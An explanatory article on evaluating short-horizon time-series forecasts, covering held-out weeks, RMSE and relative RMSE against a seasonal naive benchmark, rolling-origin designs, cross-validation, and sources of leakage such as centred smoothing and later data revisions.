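# Testing short-horizon forecasts on a held-out final week, and comparing models by RMSE

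## What a held-out week is and how it is scored

A forecasting model uses the past values of a series, such as daily sales or hourly electricity prices, to estimate future values. Comparing two models requires values that are already known, so the usual test is to hold out the most recent data, often a week, forecast those days with each model from the earlier data, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Each model is commonly scored by its root mean square error (RMSE), a single number that grows with the size of the errors.

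### Why a good fit is not enough

A week is held out because a model that closely reproduces the data it was fitted to can still forecast badly. In an invented example, a firm's daily demand from Monday to Sunday was 99, 101, 100, 108, 125, 139 and 96 units. A polynomial in time with seven coefficients passes exactly through all seven values, so its error on that week is zero. Extended by one day, the same curve forecasts demand of −160 units for the next Monday. Actual demand that Monday was 102, so a forecast that copied the previous Monday's 99 would have missed by 3.

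The same mechanism affects more realistic demand models than that polynomial. Any series mixes patterns that will recur with accidents that will not, and a flexible model can lower its error on past data by fitting the accidents, which forecasters call overfitting. *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of slides from a forecasting workshop in Kigali, notes that a model with enough parameters can always fit the data perfectly. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) observe that complex models fit a given dataset better than simple ones but tend to do worse on new data.

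The gap between training and test RMSE can be large. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) describes a published comparison in which one neural network had an RMSE of 2 on its training data and 20 on the test data. The other models went from about 6 to between 9 and 12, so choosing by training error would have selected the worst forecaster.

*Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) includes an older example, which the economist Milton Friedman reported from his own work. In 1945 he fitted a regression that used stress, temperature and composition to predict how long turbine-blade alloys would last. It did well on every relevant statistic, so he recommended two new alloys that it predicted would survive several hundred hours at high temperature. Both ruptured in less than four hours in the laboratory. Friedman was extrapolating to new materials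 rather than to later dates, so the case is only an analogy for time series.

Armstrong also reports a more relevant study, in which Pant and Starbuck (1990) ranked 13 seasonal forecasting methods by fit and by forecast accuracy. They used the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. Measured by percentage errors, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.49 for forecasts one period ahead and about 0.2 for six periods ahead, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Measured by RMSE, the correlations were slightly negative. So fit gives some information about forecast accuracy, at least when measured by percentage errors, but less for forecasts further ahead. Armstrong concludes that a model that explains none of the past variation is unlikely to forecast well, but that a close fit is weak evidence of accurate forecasts.

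In *Forecasting of the COVID-19 pandemic situation of Korea*, for example, training error was below test error throughout. In the study's first data subset, the two models that best fitted the national case counts were not the two that best forecast them.

### Hiding the end of the series

The remedy is a *backtest*, in which the forecaster picks a date in the recent past, sets aside all later observations, and forecasts them using only the data up to that date. The observations set aside form the *held-out window*, which machine-learning texts usually call the "test set", and are used only for scoring.

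The *forecast origin* is the last moment whose data the forecaster may use. The *horizon* is the number of periods from the origin to the value being forecast. For example, if the origin is Sunday evening, a forecast of Wednesday's demand has a horizon of three days. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, instead use "horizon" for the length of the whole period being forecast, so a forecast of every day next week has a horizon of seven days.

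Most models also have settings to choose, such as how many past days to use as inputs. Choosing them by comparing how well different settings forecast is called *tuning*. It requires a separate set of observations, the *validation data*, which come before the held-out window. For example, *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses a test period of 359 days, reserves the 180 days before it for tuning and for deciding when to stop training, and trains on everything earlier. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2022) lists the same separation among the good practices of its field, with the test data taken from the end of the series.

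Splitting by date in this way is still the dominant approach in forecasting benchmarks, according to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Critics of the original M-Competition objected that forecasting events that had already happened was only a pretence. Its organiser, Spyros Makridakis, responded with a second competition in which entrants forecast future events, and the findings were similar. Armstrong takes this as support for withholding recent data, at least when testing methods that extrapolate a series mechanically. He is more cautious about using it to test human judgement, because experts find it hard to set aside what they know about the outcome.

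The econometrician Francis Diebold raises a different objection in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012). He argues that full-sample procedures are simpler and more compelling for comparing *models*, as opposed to forecasts. Information criteria, for example, measure fit over the whole series and add a penalty for each extra parameter, which deals with overfitting without holding out any data. His argument is strong when the question is which model describes the data better, because a seven-day test leaves several hundred other days out of the comparison. It is weaker for a firm that wants to know how large its forecast errors will be when it runs a particular procedure every evening, because a backtest measures that procedure's errors directly, even if only over a few days.

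### Why people choose a week

Short test windows are common wherever data arrive daily or more often. *A Transformer approach for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2024) notes that most articles on electricity prices test their algorithms on periods such as a week or a month. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups scored their models on seven days. *Short-Term Prediction of COVID-19 Using Novel Hybrid Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition* compares a dozen methods on seven-day predictions. For daily deaths in the United Kingdom, its hybrid method had the lowest RMSE, 70.95, followed by a standard statistical model at 73.45. Demand planning and web traffic also have daily data with a weekly pattern. Four weeks is another popular length, and the teaching notebook *Measuring Point Forecast Error* holds back the last 28 days of a series of emergency-department demand.

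One reason to hold out a week is that it contains each weekday once. Human activity differs by weekday, and some weekdays are harder to forecast than others. A five-day window might leave out the hard ones, and a ten-day window counts three weekdays twice. Lago and colleagues cut their electricity datasets to whole numbers of weeks so that a day that is hard to predict, perhaps Monday, would not skew the scores.

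Many decisions also cover a week. *Spatio-temporal predictions of COVID-19 test positivity in Uppsala County, Sweden* forecasts the share of positive tests in each neighbourhood over the following week, partly because the county's public health agency wanted to know where to step up testing in the next week and had less need for daily estimates. The other two reasons were that most of the data were weekly and that shorter forecasts tend to be more precise. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, recommends a test set at least as long as the longest horizon the user needs, so a forecast for a seven-day decision should be tested on at least seven days.

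Holding out the final week of a year of daily data removes 7 of 365 observations, just under 2%. A long window does more harm than its share of the data suggests, because it removes the most recent days from training. Lago and colleagues ran into this problem with a 42-week validation set, which left their neural network learning from prices that were almost a year old. But seven days can reveal little about a model's accuracy, and they want a test period of at least a year.

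### Scoring the week

Write $y_t$ for the value observed on day $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ for its forecast. The forecast error is the difference,

$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t ,$$

which is positive when the forecast was too low. Over a window of $n$ days, the two commonest summaries are

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t| .$$

RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. Positive and negative errors would cancel in a plain average, but they don't in either of these measures. Taking the square root puts RMSE in the same units as the data, such as euros or cases, and MAE is already in those units.

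That makes a single RMSE hard to judge. *A COVID-19 Infection Prediction Model in Egypt Based on Deep Learning* reports an RMSE of 60.91 new cases for a seven-day forecast, which would be excellent in a country with ten thousand cases a day and poor in one with a hundred. For the same reason, RMSE cannot be compared across datasets with different volumes of demand, as *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) points out.

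A *benchmark* supplies the missing scale. It is a simple forecast, available to anyone, that a serious model ought to beat. For series with a weekly pattern the usual choice is the *seasonal naive forecast*, which repeats the value from the same weekday of the week before. The comparison is worth making even when the outcome looks obvious. Armstrong cites a 1984 study of 98 annual series of consumer-product sales in which simply repeating the last value was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods. Dividing a model's RMSE by that of the benchmark on the same dates gives the *relative RMSE*:

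$$\text{relative RMSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{benchmark}}} .$$

A value below 1 means that the model's RMSE was lower than the benchmark's on those dates.

The firm's held-out window is the next week. The firm fitted two models, A and B, before the week began and did not refit either during the week. It made each day's forecast the evening before, so every forecast has a horizon of one day and the origin moves forward each evening. This makes the test a small case of *rolling-origin evaluation*. The seasonal naive forecasts are the previous week's demand, the same seven numbers that the polynomial fitted perfectly. Errors are in brackets.

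| Day | Demand | Model A | Model B | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 102 | 100 (2) | 98 (4) | 99 (3) |
| Tuesday | 98 | 100 (−2) | 102 (−4) | 101 (−3) |
| Wednesday | 105 | 103 (2) | 101 (4) | 100 (5) |
| Thursday | 110 | 112 (−2) | 114 (−4) | 108 (2) |
| Friday | 131 | 128 (3) | 127 (4) | 125 (6) |
| Saturday | 150 | 140 (10) | 146 (4) | 139 (11) |
| Sunday | 90 | 95 (−5) | 94 (−4) | 96 (−6) |

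Model A's squared errors are 4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 100 and 25, which add up to 150. Dividing by seven gives an average of 21.43, and the square root of that is the RMSE, 4.63. Model B missed by 4 units every day, so its squared errors add up to 112, their average is 16 and its RMSE is 4.00. The squared errors of the seasonal naive forecast add up to 240, so its RMSE is 5.86.

| | RMSE | Relative RMSE | MAE |
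|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.63 | 0.79 | 3.71 |
| Model B | 4.00 | 0.68 | 4.00 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.86 | 1.00 | 5.14 |

Both models beat the benchmark, A by 21% and B by 32%. The choice of benchmark doesn't affect the ranking of A and B, because both scores are divided by the same number. Lago and colleagues make this point about the corresponding ratio of MAEs.

B's RMSE is 14% lower than A's, since 4.00 divided by 4.63 is 0.86. But A has the lower MAE (last column) for the same forecasts on the same seven days, so the firm has reason to hesitate before choosing B. Whichever measure it prefers, the firm will be using the model in other weeks, for which it has no scores yet.

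## Setting up the test: origins, horizons and refitting

A backtest helps with a decision only if its forecasts are made under the same conditions as the real ones. Before splitting any data, the forecaster therefore has to settle how far ahead the decision requires forecasts, how often it requires new ones, and which data will be available when each one is made.

The firm in the example forecasts each evening for the next day, which suits a decision such as how many drivers to book for the morning. If it ordered a week's stock every Sunday evening, it would need forecasts for all seven days at once. It could not judge the likely errors in those forecasts from the RMSEs of 4.63 and 4.00, which measure next-day errors.

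A forecast's horizon depends on when its data arrive, which is easy to overlook. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that forecasts one day ahead from statistics on the whole of the current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five can only use it the next day, as a same-day model. Similarly, if Monday's sales total reaches the firm's database only on Tuesday morning, a forecast made on Monday evening has its origin on Sunday, so Tuesday is two days ahead.

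### One origin or many

In the simplest design, a *fixed-origin* test, the forecaster predicts all seven days of the held-out week from one starting point, say the Sunday evening before it. This gives only one error at each horizon, from one day ahead to seven. If the six-day-ahead forecast misses badly, nobody can tell whether the model is poor at that horizon or that Saturday was odd.

A rolling-origin evaluation repeats the exercise from a series of later dates. With 52 weekly origins there are 52 errors at each horizon and 364 in all. If the origins are $o_1, \dots, o_m$, the RMSE at horizon $h$ is

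$$\text{RMSE}_h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(y_{o_i+h} - \hat{y}_{o_i+h \mid o_i}\right)^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_{o_i+h \mid o_i}$ is the forecast for day $o_i+h$ made with data up to $o_i$. The squared errors are pooled before taking the root. Averaging 52 weekly RMSEs gives a different number, which is never higher and usually lower.

Later authors still cite Tashman's (2000) guidelines for such tests. For a single series, he recommends rolling origins, re-estimating the model's coefficients as the origin moves, and using several test periods. Hewamalage and colleagues explain his reasoning that a test needs enough forecasts at each horizon and that its result should not depend on one phase of business. A held-out week that falls in a sale or a school holiday meets neither requirement. Tashman also found that few forecasting programs of the time implemented these tests adequately.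 This is less of an obstacle now that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, includes a function for time-ordered splits.

The forecaster also has to choose the spacing of the origins. The table compares four designs for daily data.

| Design | Origins | Errors at each horizon | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One origin, seven days ahead | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Daily origins for a week, one day ahead | 7 | 7 (one horizon only) | 7 |
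| Weekly origins for 52 weeks, seven days ahead | 52 | 52 | 364 |
| Daily origins within the same 52 weeks, seven days ahead | 358 | 358 | 2,506 |

The 2,506 errors in the last row contain less information than 2,506 independent errors would, because they come from the same 364 days, most of which the model forecasts seven times. But with daily origins, unlike weekly ones, every weekday occurs at every horizon. If every origin is a Sunday evening, Monday is always one day ahead and Saturday always six, so a high RMSE at six days could mean either that the model loses accuracy with distance or that Saturdays are hard to forecast. For a firm that forecasts only on Sundays, the distinction doesn't matter, and weekly origins reproduce its situation exactly.

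### Why a week's path and seven daily forecasts don't compare

The first two designs in the table measure different things, although both produce seven errors for the same seven days and a report could describe either as "RMSE on a held-out week". In the fixed-origin design, the forecaster predicts the whole week at once, so Sunday's forecast uses no data from Monday to Saturday. In the daily design, each day's outcome is added to the model's data before it forecasts the next day.

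A random walk shows how much this can matter. Suppose each day's value equals the previous day's plus an unpredictable shock with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best forecast at any horizon is the last known value, and its error $h$ days ahead is the sum of $h$ independent shocks, with variance $h\sigma^2$. One-day-ahead forecasts therefore have an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$ and an RMSE of about $\sigma$ over many days. For the seven-day path, the average expected squared error is

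$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6+7}{7}\,\sigma^2 = 4\sigma^2 ,$$

so the RMSE is about $2\sigma$. The same model, on the same series, appears twice as accurate when it receives daily updates.

Hewamalage and colleagues forecast a real monthly series with a yearly pattern by repeating the last known value. The same method had an RMSE of 31.23 when the origin moved forward and 37.10, or 19% higher, when it stayed fixed.

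Dividing a model's RMSE by a benchmark's does not necessarily make results from the two designs comparable. The firm already had all seven seasonal naive forecasts on Sunday evening, so the benchmark's RMSE is 5.86 under either design. A model that uses the previous day's demand would probably do worse without daily updates, so its relative RMSE would rise even though neither the model nor the benchmark had changed. To compare relative RMSEs, the forecast horizon and the updating schedule have to match, as well as the test dates.

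### What the model learns from at each origin

As the origin moves forward, the forecaster can treat the training data in three ways. An *expanding* window keeps all past data and adds the new. A *sliding* window, which many authors call a rolling window, drops the oldest data as it adds the new, so its length stays constant. A *fixed* training set does not change.

With a fixed set, the model can still receive new observations as inputs. A model that forecasts tomorrow from the last seven days of demand uses today's figure even if nobody has re-estimated its coefficients since January. Tashman calls feeding in new data *updating* and refitting the model to them *recalibrating*. The firm updated models A and B during its held-out week but did not recalibrate them.

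Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasters usually refit traditional statistical models at every origin, since this takes little computation. Machine-learning models more often receive new inputs and are retrained only periodically, or when the behaviour of the series appears to have changed. Computing time explains much of this difference. Refitting one model at 52 weekly origins takes 52 fits, and daily origins over the same year take about seven times as many, before any tuning. Tashman's advice to recalibrate makes sense for a forecaster who will also refit in use, but a firm that plans to retrain once a quarter would be testing a procedure it won't use if its backtest refitted the model nightly.

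The choice between expanding and sliding windows depends on how long old data stay useful. Suppose a firm has 104 weeks of data and tests on the last 52. An expanding window starts with 52 weeks of training data and ends with 103, an average of 77.5, while a sliding window always has 52. If demand behaves as it did two years ago, the extra data should help. If customers' habits have changed, the old weeks may bias the forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, and add that the choice makes little difference to methods that already give old data almost no weight.

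Whichever window the firm uses, testing on more of the past leaves less for training. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves a simple limit. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of the data that any of the fitted models trains on, and $\beta$ the share that the test covers. If training data always precede test data, then

$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 .$$

The model for the first test day can train only on earlier days. If the test covers the last 52 of 104 weeks, that model trains on at most half the data. Holding out only the final week gives it 99% of the data, but the test then covers only 1% of the period.

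### The gap before the first test origin

There are two common ways to forecast several days ahead. An *iterated* forecast predicts tomorrow, then uses that prediction as input to predict the day after, and so on. A *direct* forecast comes from a model trained specifically to predict $h$ days ahead. Each of its training rows pairs the information available on day $t$ with the value on day $t+h$. Comparing one model's direct forecasts with another's iterated forecasts can be misleading, because errors accumulate in iterated forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues cite Zeng and others, who attributed most of the apparent advantage of transformers, a type of neural network, in long-range forecasting to comparisons of direct forecasts from transformers with iterated forecasts from older methods.

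Direct training requires a gap between the last training row and the first test origin. Suppose the horizon is three days and the first test origin is Sunday evening. The training row for Thursday has Sunday's demand as its target, which the firm knows. The targets for Friday and Saturday are Monday's and Tuesday's demand, which are not yet known on Sunday evening. The forecaster must therefore drop both rows, even though their dates fall before the origin.

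A row can enter training only if $t + h$ is no later than the origin. This excludes the last $h-1$ rows before the first test origin: none for a one-day horizon, two for three days and six for seven. For a seven-day horizon, the targets of the six excluded rows are demand on Monday to Saturday of the held-out week. If the firm is testing a whole week's path and keeps these rows, it trains its seven-day model on days that it uses to score the others.

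Software does not always set the gap automatically. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), which describes a free forecasting application, explains that users have to set it themselves when they evaluate on a single test period. The problem does not arise in the application's rolling-origin mode, because at each origin the program fits the model only to rows whose targets are already known.

### Where the validation data go

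The validation data used for tuning must also come after the data used for fitting, with the same gap of $h-1$ rows in between. The firm could fit the model with each candidate group of settings to the data up to four weeks before the held-out week, compare the forecasts over those four weeks, and keep the best settings. It would then refit the model with those settings to all the data before the held-out week, including the four validation weeks, and forecast the held-out week once.

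In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster can repeat this whole sequence at every origin, which is called *nested* validation. An inner split chooses the settings, and an outer split measures the error of the resulting forecasts. The test then covers the tuning as well as the model, which matters if the firm will retune in use. With 20 candidate settings, 52 origins require 1,040 fits for tuning and another 52 for the forecasts. The forecaster can reduce this computation by tuning once, on data earlier than the first test origin, and keeping those settings for the rest of the test. Choosing settings by their error on the held-out days would make the final RMSE look better than it should, although it would save still more work.

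### Is time order necessary?

The standard method in most of machine learning is *k-fold cross-validation*. The analyst shuffles the observations and divides them into $k$ groups. For each group, the analyst trains a model on the other groups and tests it on that one. Every observation is used for both training and testing, so the method avoids the limit that Li proves for time-ordered tests, but it does so by training on days that come after the test days.

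Li shows the danger with simulated data. He generated 3,000 random values with no predictable pattern and had a model forecast the sum of the next 20 values from smoothed averages of past ones. Neighbouring days have nearly the same inputs and nearly the same target, since their sums share 19 of 20 terms. The model copied the target of the most similar day in its training data. With shuffled five-fold cross-validation, that day was often next to the test day, and forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.32, although the true correlation was zero. When Li divided the series into five unbroken blocks instead, the correlation fell to 0.004. Both versions trained on the same amount of future data, so the false skill came from how close those data were to the test days.

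Cross-validation on time series therefore usually holds out blocks of consecutive days, often with a few days removed on either side. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez found no practical harm from using cross-validation on *stationary* series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. The error estimates from cross-validation were also more robust than those from a single block at the end of the series.

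Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) prove in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that even shuffled cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series only from its own recent values, provided that the errors are uncorrelated. Correlated errors are a sign that the model has missed some pattern in the data, and Hewamalage and colleagues explain that cross-validation will then understate the true error. They suggest testing the errors for correlation first. They also point out that some models, such as exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks, process a series in order and cannot sensibly be trained on one with days missing at random.

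Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, compared eight ways of estimating forecast error on simulated series that drifted gradually. Even fairly small drift often gave cross-validation the largest bias and variance, and time-ordered tests did better. When the drift was very strong, a single test block at the end of the series had the lowest variance. On daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015, shuffled cross-validation again did worst, and the gap between cross-validation and the time-ordered tests was around 10% of the estimated error.

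An earlier comparison on 174 real series supports the same conclusion. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, summarise that study's advice as blocked cross-validation for stationary series and a holdout repeated at several randomly chosen dates for non-stationary ones. Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in that comparison could not handle non-stationary data, so the result may partly reflect poor models. Removing a predictable trend or seasonal pattern first may leave a series stationary enough for cross-validation, but no scheme helps with a sudden change that lies entirely in the future.

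These studies all measure how closely a test estimates a model's error, but a test with inaccurate estimates can still pick the right model. If it overstates every model's error by 20%, for example, it still ranks them correctly. Cerqueira and colleagues studied model selection directly, using 3,111 series and 50 candidate models. With each of ten testing methods, they chose a model based on the first 70% of a series, then used the remaining 30% to find which candidate was best. The chosen model was the best one only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice.

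Choosing the wrong model usually added little error, because many of the 50 candidates were variants of the same few algorithms. With the best testing methods, the chosen model's RMSE was typically 0.28% above the lowest available. A single holdout was the worst method, at 0.58%. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, its gap was typically 2.25%, compared with about 1.2% to 1.8% for the other methods. Shuffled cross-validation estimates error poorly, but it was among the better ways to choose a model on these shorter series. Each single holdout in the study contained roughly a hundred observations or more, so a holdout of seven days would presumably have chosen worse.

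For a firm with one series of daily demand, this evidence favours time-ordered tests from several origins, because demand tends to drift and the firm wants a realistic estimate of forecast error as well as a ranking of models. Cross-validation is more attractive when the series is short and stable and the firm only needs to choose between models.

A retailer with thousands of products can also train a single model on all of them and test it on products it has not seen. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, tried this with ten neural network designs on 11 datasets, scoring forecasts by MAE relative to that of the seasonal naive forecast. When 30% of the series were new at test time, validating on unseen series led to better model choices, with average scores of 0.857 to 0.877 against 0.883 for splitting by time alone. When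 no new series appeared, splitting by time was better, at 0.849 against 0.859 to 0.871. The better way to choose a model therefore depends on whether the retailer expects to forecast new products. Splitting by time gave the closest estimates of later error in both settings.

### Refitting before use

Once the firm has chosen a model, the usual last step is to keep its settings and refit it to all the data, including the held-out week, so that it learns from the most recent demand. The refitted model is untested, and the firm can't use the held-out week to test it because the model has now trained on those days.

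The backtest is still relevant because it tested the procedure that produced the model. If the series is stationary and more data improve the model, the refitted version should be slightly more accurate than the tested ones, and the backtest will have overstated its error. Li derives this formally and bounds the overstatement by the difference in accuracy between a model trained on the smallest training set in the test and one trained on all the data. Holding out one week from a year of data means training on 358 days instead of 365, which should hardly matter. In a rolling-origin test that starts with half the data, the smaller training sets can matter a good deal and can also affect how the models rank. A flexible model often needs more data than a simple one, so early origins may favour a simple model that would be less accurate once both were trained on the full history.

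Cerqueira and colleagues' results for datasets without new series are consistent with this argument. They refitted every model to all the available data and then scored it on later dates. Estimates from splitting by time were too low in 31% of cases, so most were cautious. They were off by 0.092 on average, which is not negligible when the chosen models scored about 0.85.

If demand drifts and becomes harder to forecast, a refitted model can do worse than its backtest despite having more data, and the firm could not have learned this from the test. Li acknowledges that some learning methods also get worse with more data over some range of dataset sizes. The firm can easily check the refit by forecasting the coming week with both the tested and the refitted model. Seven extra days in a year of data should barely change the forecasts, so a large difference suggests a fault in the refit or a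 model that is too sensitive to its latest inputs. To measure the refitted model's accuracy, the firm has to save its forecasts as it makes them and score them when the demand figures arrive.

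## How the held-out days can reach the model

A forecaster can split a series at the right date and still give a model information that was not available at the forecast origin. This is called *leakage*. It usually makes a model's RMSE lower in the backtest than in use, and it can change which model has the lowest RMSE. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that leakage happens more easily in forecasting than in other machine-learning tasks and can be harder to avoid.

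Information from the held-out days can reach the model through data preparation, predictors whose values nobody knew at the time of the forecast, later corrections to the data, or the earlier training of a pretrained model. Tuning on the held-out days is a different fault, because the forecaster uses those days to choose the model's settings.

### Preparing the whole series at once

Forecasters often smooth a noisy series before modelling it. A centred seven-day average replaces each value with the mean of that day, the three days before it and the three days after it. For the firm's last training day, a Sunday, the centred average is

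$$\frac{108+125+139+96+102+98+105}{7} = 110.4 .$$

The last three numbers in the sum are demand on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday of the held-out week.

A model can recover individual days from such averages. The centred average for the Friday before the held-out week covers six days that the firm knows by Sunday evening, plus Monday. Seven times that average is 771 and the six known days add up to 669, so Monday's demand is 102. The same arithmetic holds in every training row, so a linear regression will learn it if its inputs are the last six days of demand and the smoothed value from two days ago. Its one-day-ahead forecasts for the held-out week would have an RMSE of zero. The model would be useless on a real Sunday evening, because the firm can't calculate Friday's centred average until Monday is over. A *trailing* average, which covers a day and the six days before it, avoids the problem.

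Scaling usually leaks much less. Many models need their inputs on a common scale, for example with the lowest value in the series at 0 and the highest at 1. If the firm had only its two weeks of data and scaled them together, the held-out Saturday's 150 would set the top of the scale and the busiest training day would reach only 0.82. That is a clue that a busier day is coming, but in a year of data some earlier day would probably have set the maximum. Gogas measured the effect of two similar steps, filling in missing values and clipping outliers. Doing them once on all the training rows, instead of separately within each cross-validation fold, changed the validation scores by 0.03 or less.

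Variable selection can distort the score far more. Another of Gogas's tests used 80 rows and 120 candidate predictors, all pure noise. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, so guessing gives 0.50. The AUC was 0.77 when the program selected predictors once on all the training rows and then cross-validated the model, and 0.42 when it repeated the selection inside each fold without the validation rows.

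The false skill comes from the number of candidate predictors. Over 80 rows, the correlation between a noise predictor and the target typically lies within about 0.11 of zero, but the largest of 120 such correlations will usually be around 0.3. Selecting on all the rows keeps the predictors that happen to match the target in the validation rows too, which makes the validation score better than it should be. Gogas's program selected predictors this way in its manual mode until a reviewer pointed out the mistake.

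A less obvious case is *decomposition*, in which the forecaster splits a series into slow and fast components, forecasts each one and adds the forecasts together. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 earlier works that decomposed a whole dataset before dividing it into training and test data. The usual algorithms fit the components to all the dates together, so each new observation changes the components on earlier dates. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves this for one common method, the empirical wavelet transform.

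Splitting the data first does not solve the problem if the forecaster then decomposes the whole test period at once. In *VMDNet*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead decompose each input window separately. Their model forecasts hourly electricity demand from the previous 336 hours and decomposes only those hours. They did not measure how much the usual practice lowers the error. They note that with short windows, the components are less distinct and can change character from one window to the next.

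Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of a related mistake. They forecast daily temperature with an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a series in order. Each training example paired a window of ten past days with the temperature one, two or three days ahead. In the leaky version, they built these examples before splitting them into training and test sets. In the clean version, they split the series first. The table shows how far the leaky RMSE fell below the clean one.

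| Days ahead | Single split by date | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| 2 | −2.5% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 20.5% |

The difference between the columns makes sense because, in cross-validation, the training examples just after a test block have test days among their inputs. With a single split by date, an example that crosses the boundary has training days as inputs and a test day as its target, as in a real forecast. Almost nothing can leak, so the small differences look like noise. The large differences are also uncertain. At two days ahead, the clean cross-validation RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.47 across repeated runs, more than the 0.40 gap between the two versions. The study also covers only one temperature series.

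The solution for all these steps is to estimate scaling limits, components and lists of selected variables only from data up to the forecast origin, then apply them unchanged to later days. Filling gaps needs the same care, since interpolating a missing Monday from Sunday and Tuesday uses Tuesday's value.

To check whether the remedy worked, the forecaster can replace every value after the origin with an absurd number, such as 9,999, and rerun the whole procedure, including the data preparation. If the forecasts from that origin change, later data reached the model. In a rolling-origin test, this check is worth repeating at several origins.

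### Predictors that nobody had yet

Demand for cold drinks depends on temperature, and historical weather files make it easy to add each day's temperature to a model. But on Sunday evening the firm has only a forecast of Monday's temperature, which may be wrong. Hewamalage and colleagues count using data that become available only later as a form of leakage.

Suppose each extra degree raises demand by $b$ units, weather forecasts have errors with standard deviation $\tau$, and the model's remaining errors are independent of these, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A backtest with observed temperatures has an RMSE of about $\sigma$. In use, the same model's RMSE is about

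$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + b^2\tau^2} .$$

If $\sigma$ is 4 units, $b$ is 2 units per degree and $\tau$ is 2 degrees, the RMSE rises from 4.0 to 5.7. The firm's seasonal naive forecast has an RMSE of 5.86, so a model that seemed much better would be about as good. The increase in RMSE is larger at longer horizons, because weather forecasts become less accurate. The leak also distorts comparisons between models, because it helps only those that use the weather.

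The proper test uses the weather forecasts that were available at each origin. If nobody saved them, the forecaster can substitute the normal temperature for the time of year or leave temperature out of the model. A backtest with observed weather can still help separate errors in the demand model from errors in the weather forecast, as long as the forecaster does not present its RMSE as the error to expect in use.

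A model can legitimately use some predictors for future dates. The firm knows next week's weekdays and public holidays, and it knows its own promotions if it planned them before the origin. As with sales totals that arrive late, a predictor's value must have been available by the origin, so it helps to record when each value became available as well as the date it describes. A suspiciously accurate predictor may contain the sales being forecast. For example, the number of deliveries made on a day may forecast that day's demand almost perfectly because it is another record of the same sales. Gogas's program displays a warning when one predictor alone reproduces the target.

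Even careful studies sometimes relax this rule. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) tested whether five additional data sources improved forecasts of COVID-19 cases between June and December 2020. One source was Google searches about loss of smell or taste, which Google began publishing only in September, with a delay of at least a week. The study treated these data as available immediately, and the authors explain that the delay was not inherent in the data. The result for this source therefore estimates how much the search data could have helped if published promptly, which is more than they could have helped a forecaster that summer.

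### Data that were corrected later

Recent observations are often incomplete. Shops and hospitals report late, and agencies find mistakes, so a figure can change for weeks after it is first published. In one US region, the first estimate of the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness in the third week of 2015 was 6.2%. A week later the estimate was 5.6%, and the final figure was 5.0%, according to *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*. *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends* reports that revisions to this series can reach 25% in either direction and continue for 40 weeks. The revisions do not simply average out, because first reports are generally too low early in the flu season and too high towards its end, as *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* explains.

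A *data vintage* is the data as they stood on a given date. Most backtests ignore vintages. The forecaster downloads today's file, cuts it at the forecast origin and treats what remains as the data available then. Economists call this a *pseudo-real-time* test, and *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that it may exaggerate a model's performance. Today's figure for the last day before the origin can include reports that arrived during the held-out week. Overwriting the held-out values with 9,999 will not reveal this leak, because it is in figures dated before the origin.

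In *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018) measured the effect by running the same flu forecasting methods twice for the 2016–17 season, once with the figures available each week and once with the final figures. At the shortest horizon, all three methods used the same estimate, built from internet searches and other online data. Its average error was 15.0% of the true value with the figures available at the time and 11.7% with the final ones, a 22% reduction. At four weeks ahead, using the final figures changed the errors by no more than 3%. The table gives average errors two weeks ahead.

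| Method | Figures of the time | Final figures |
|---|---|---|
| Model of disease transmission | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Average of two statistical methods | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| Combination of eight models | 16.5% | 16.1% |

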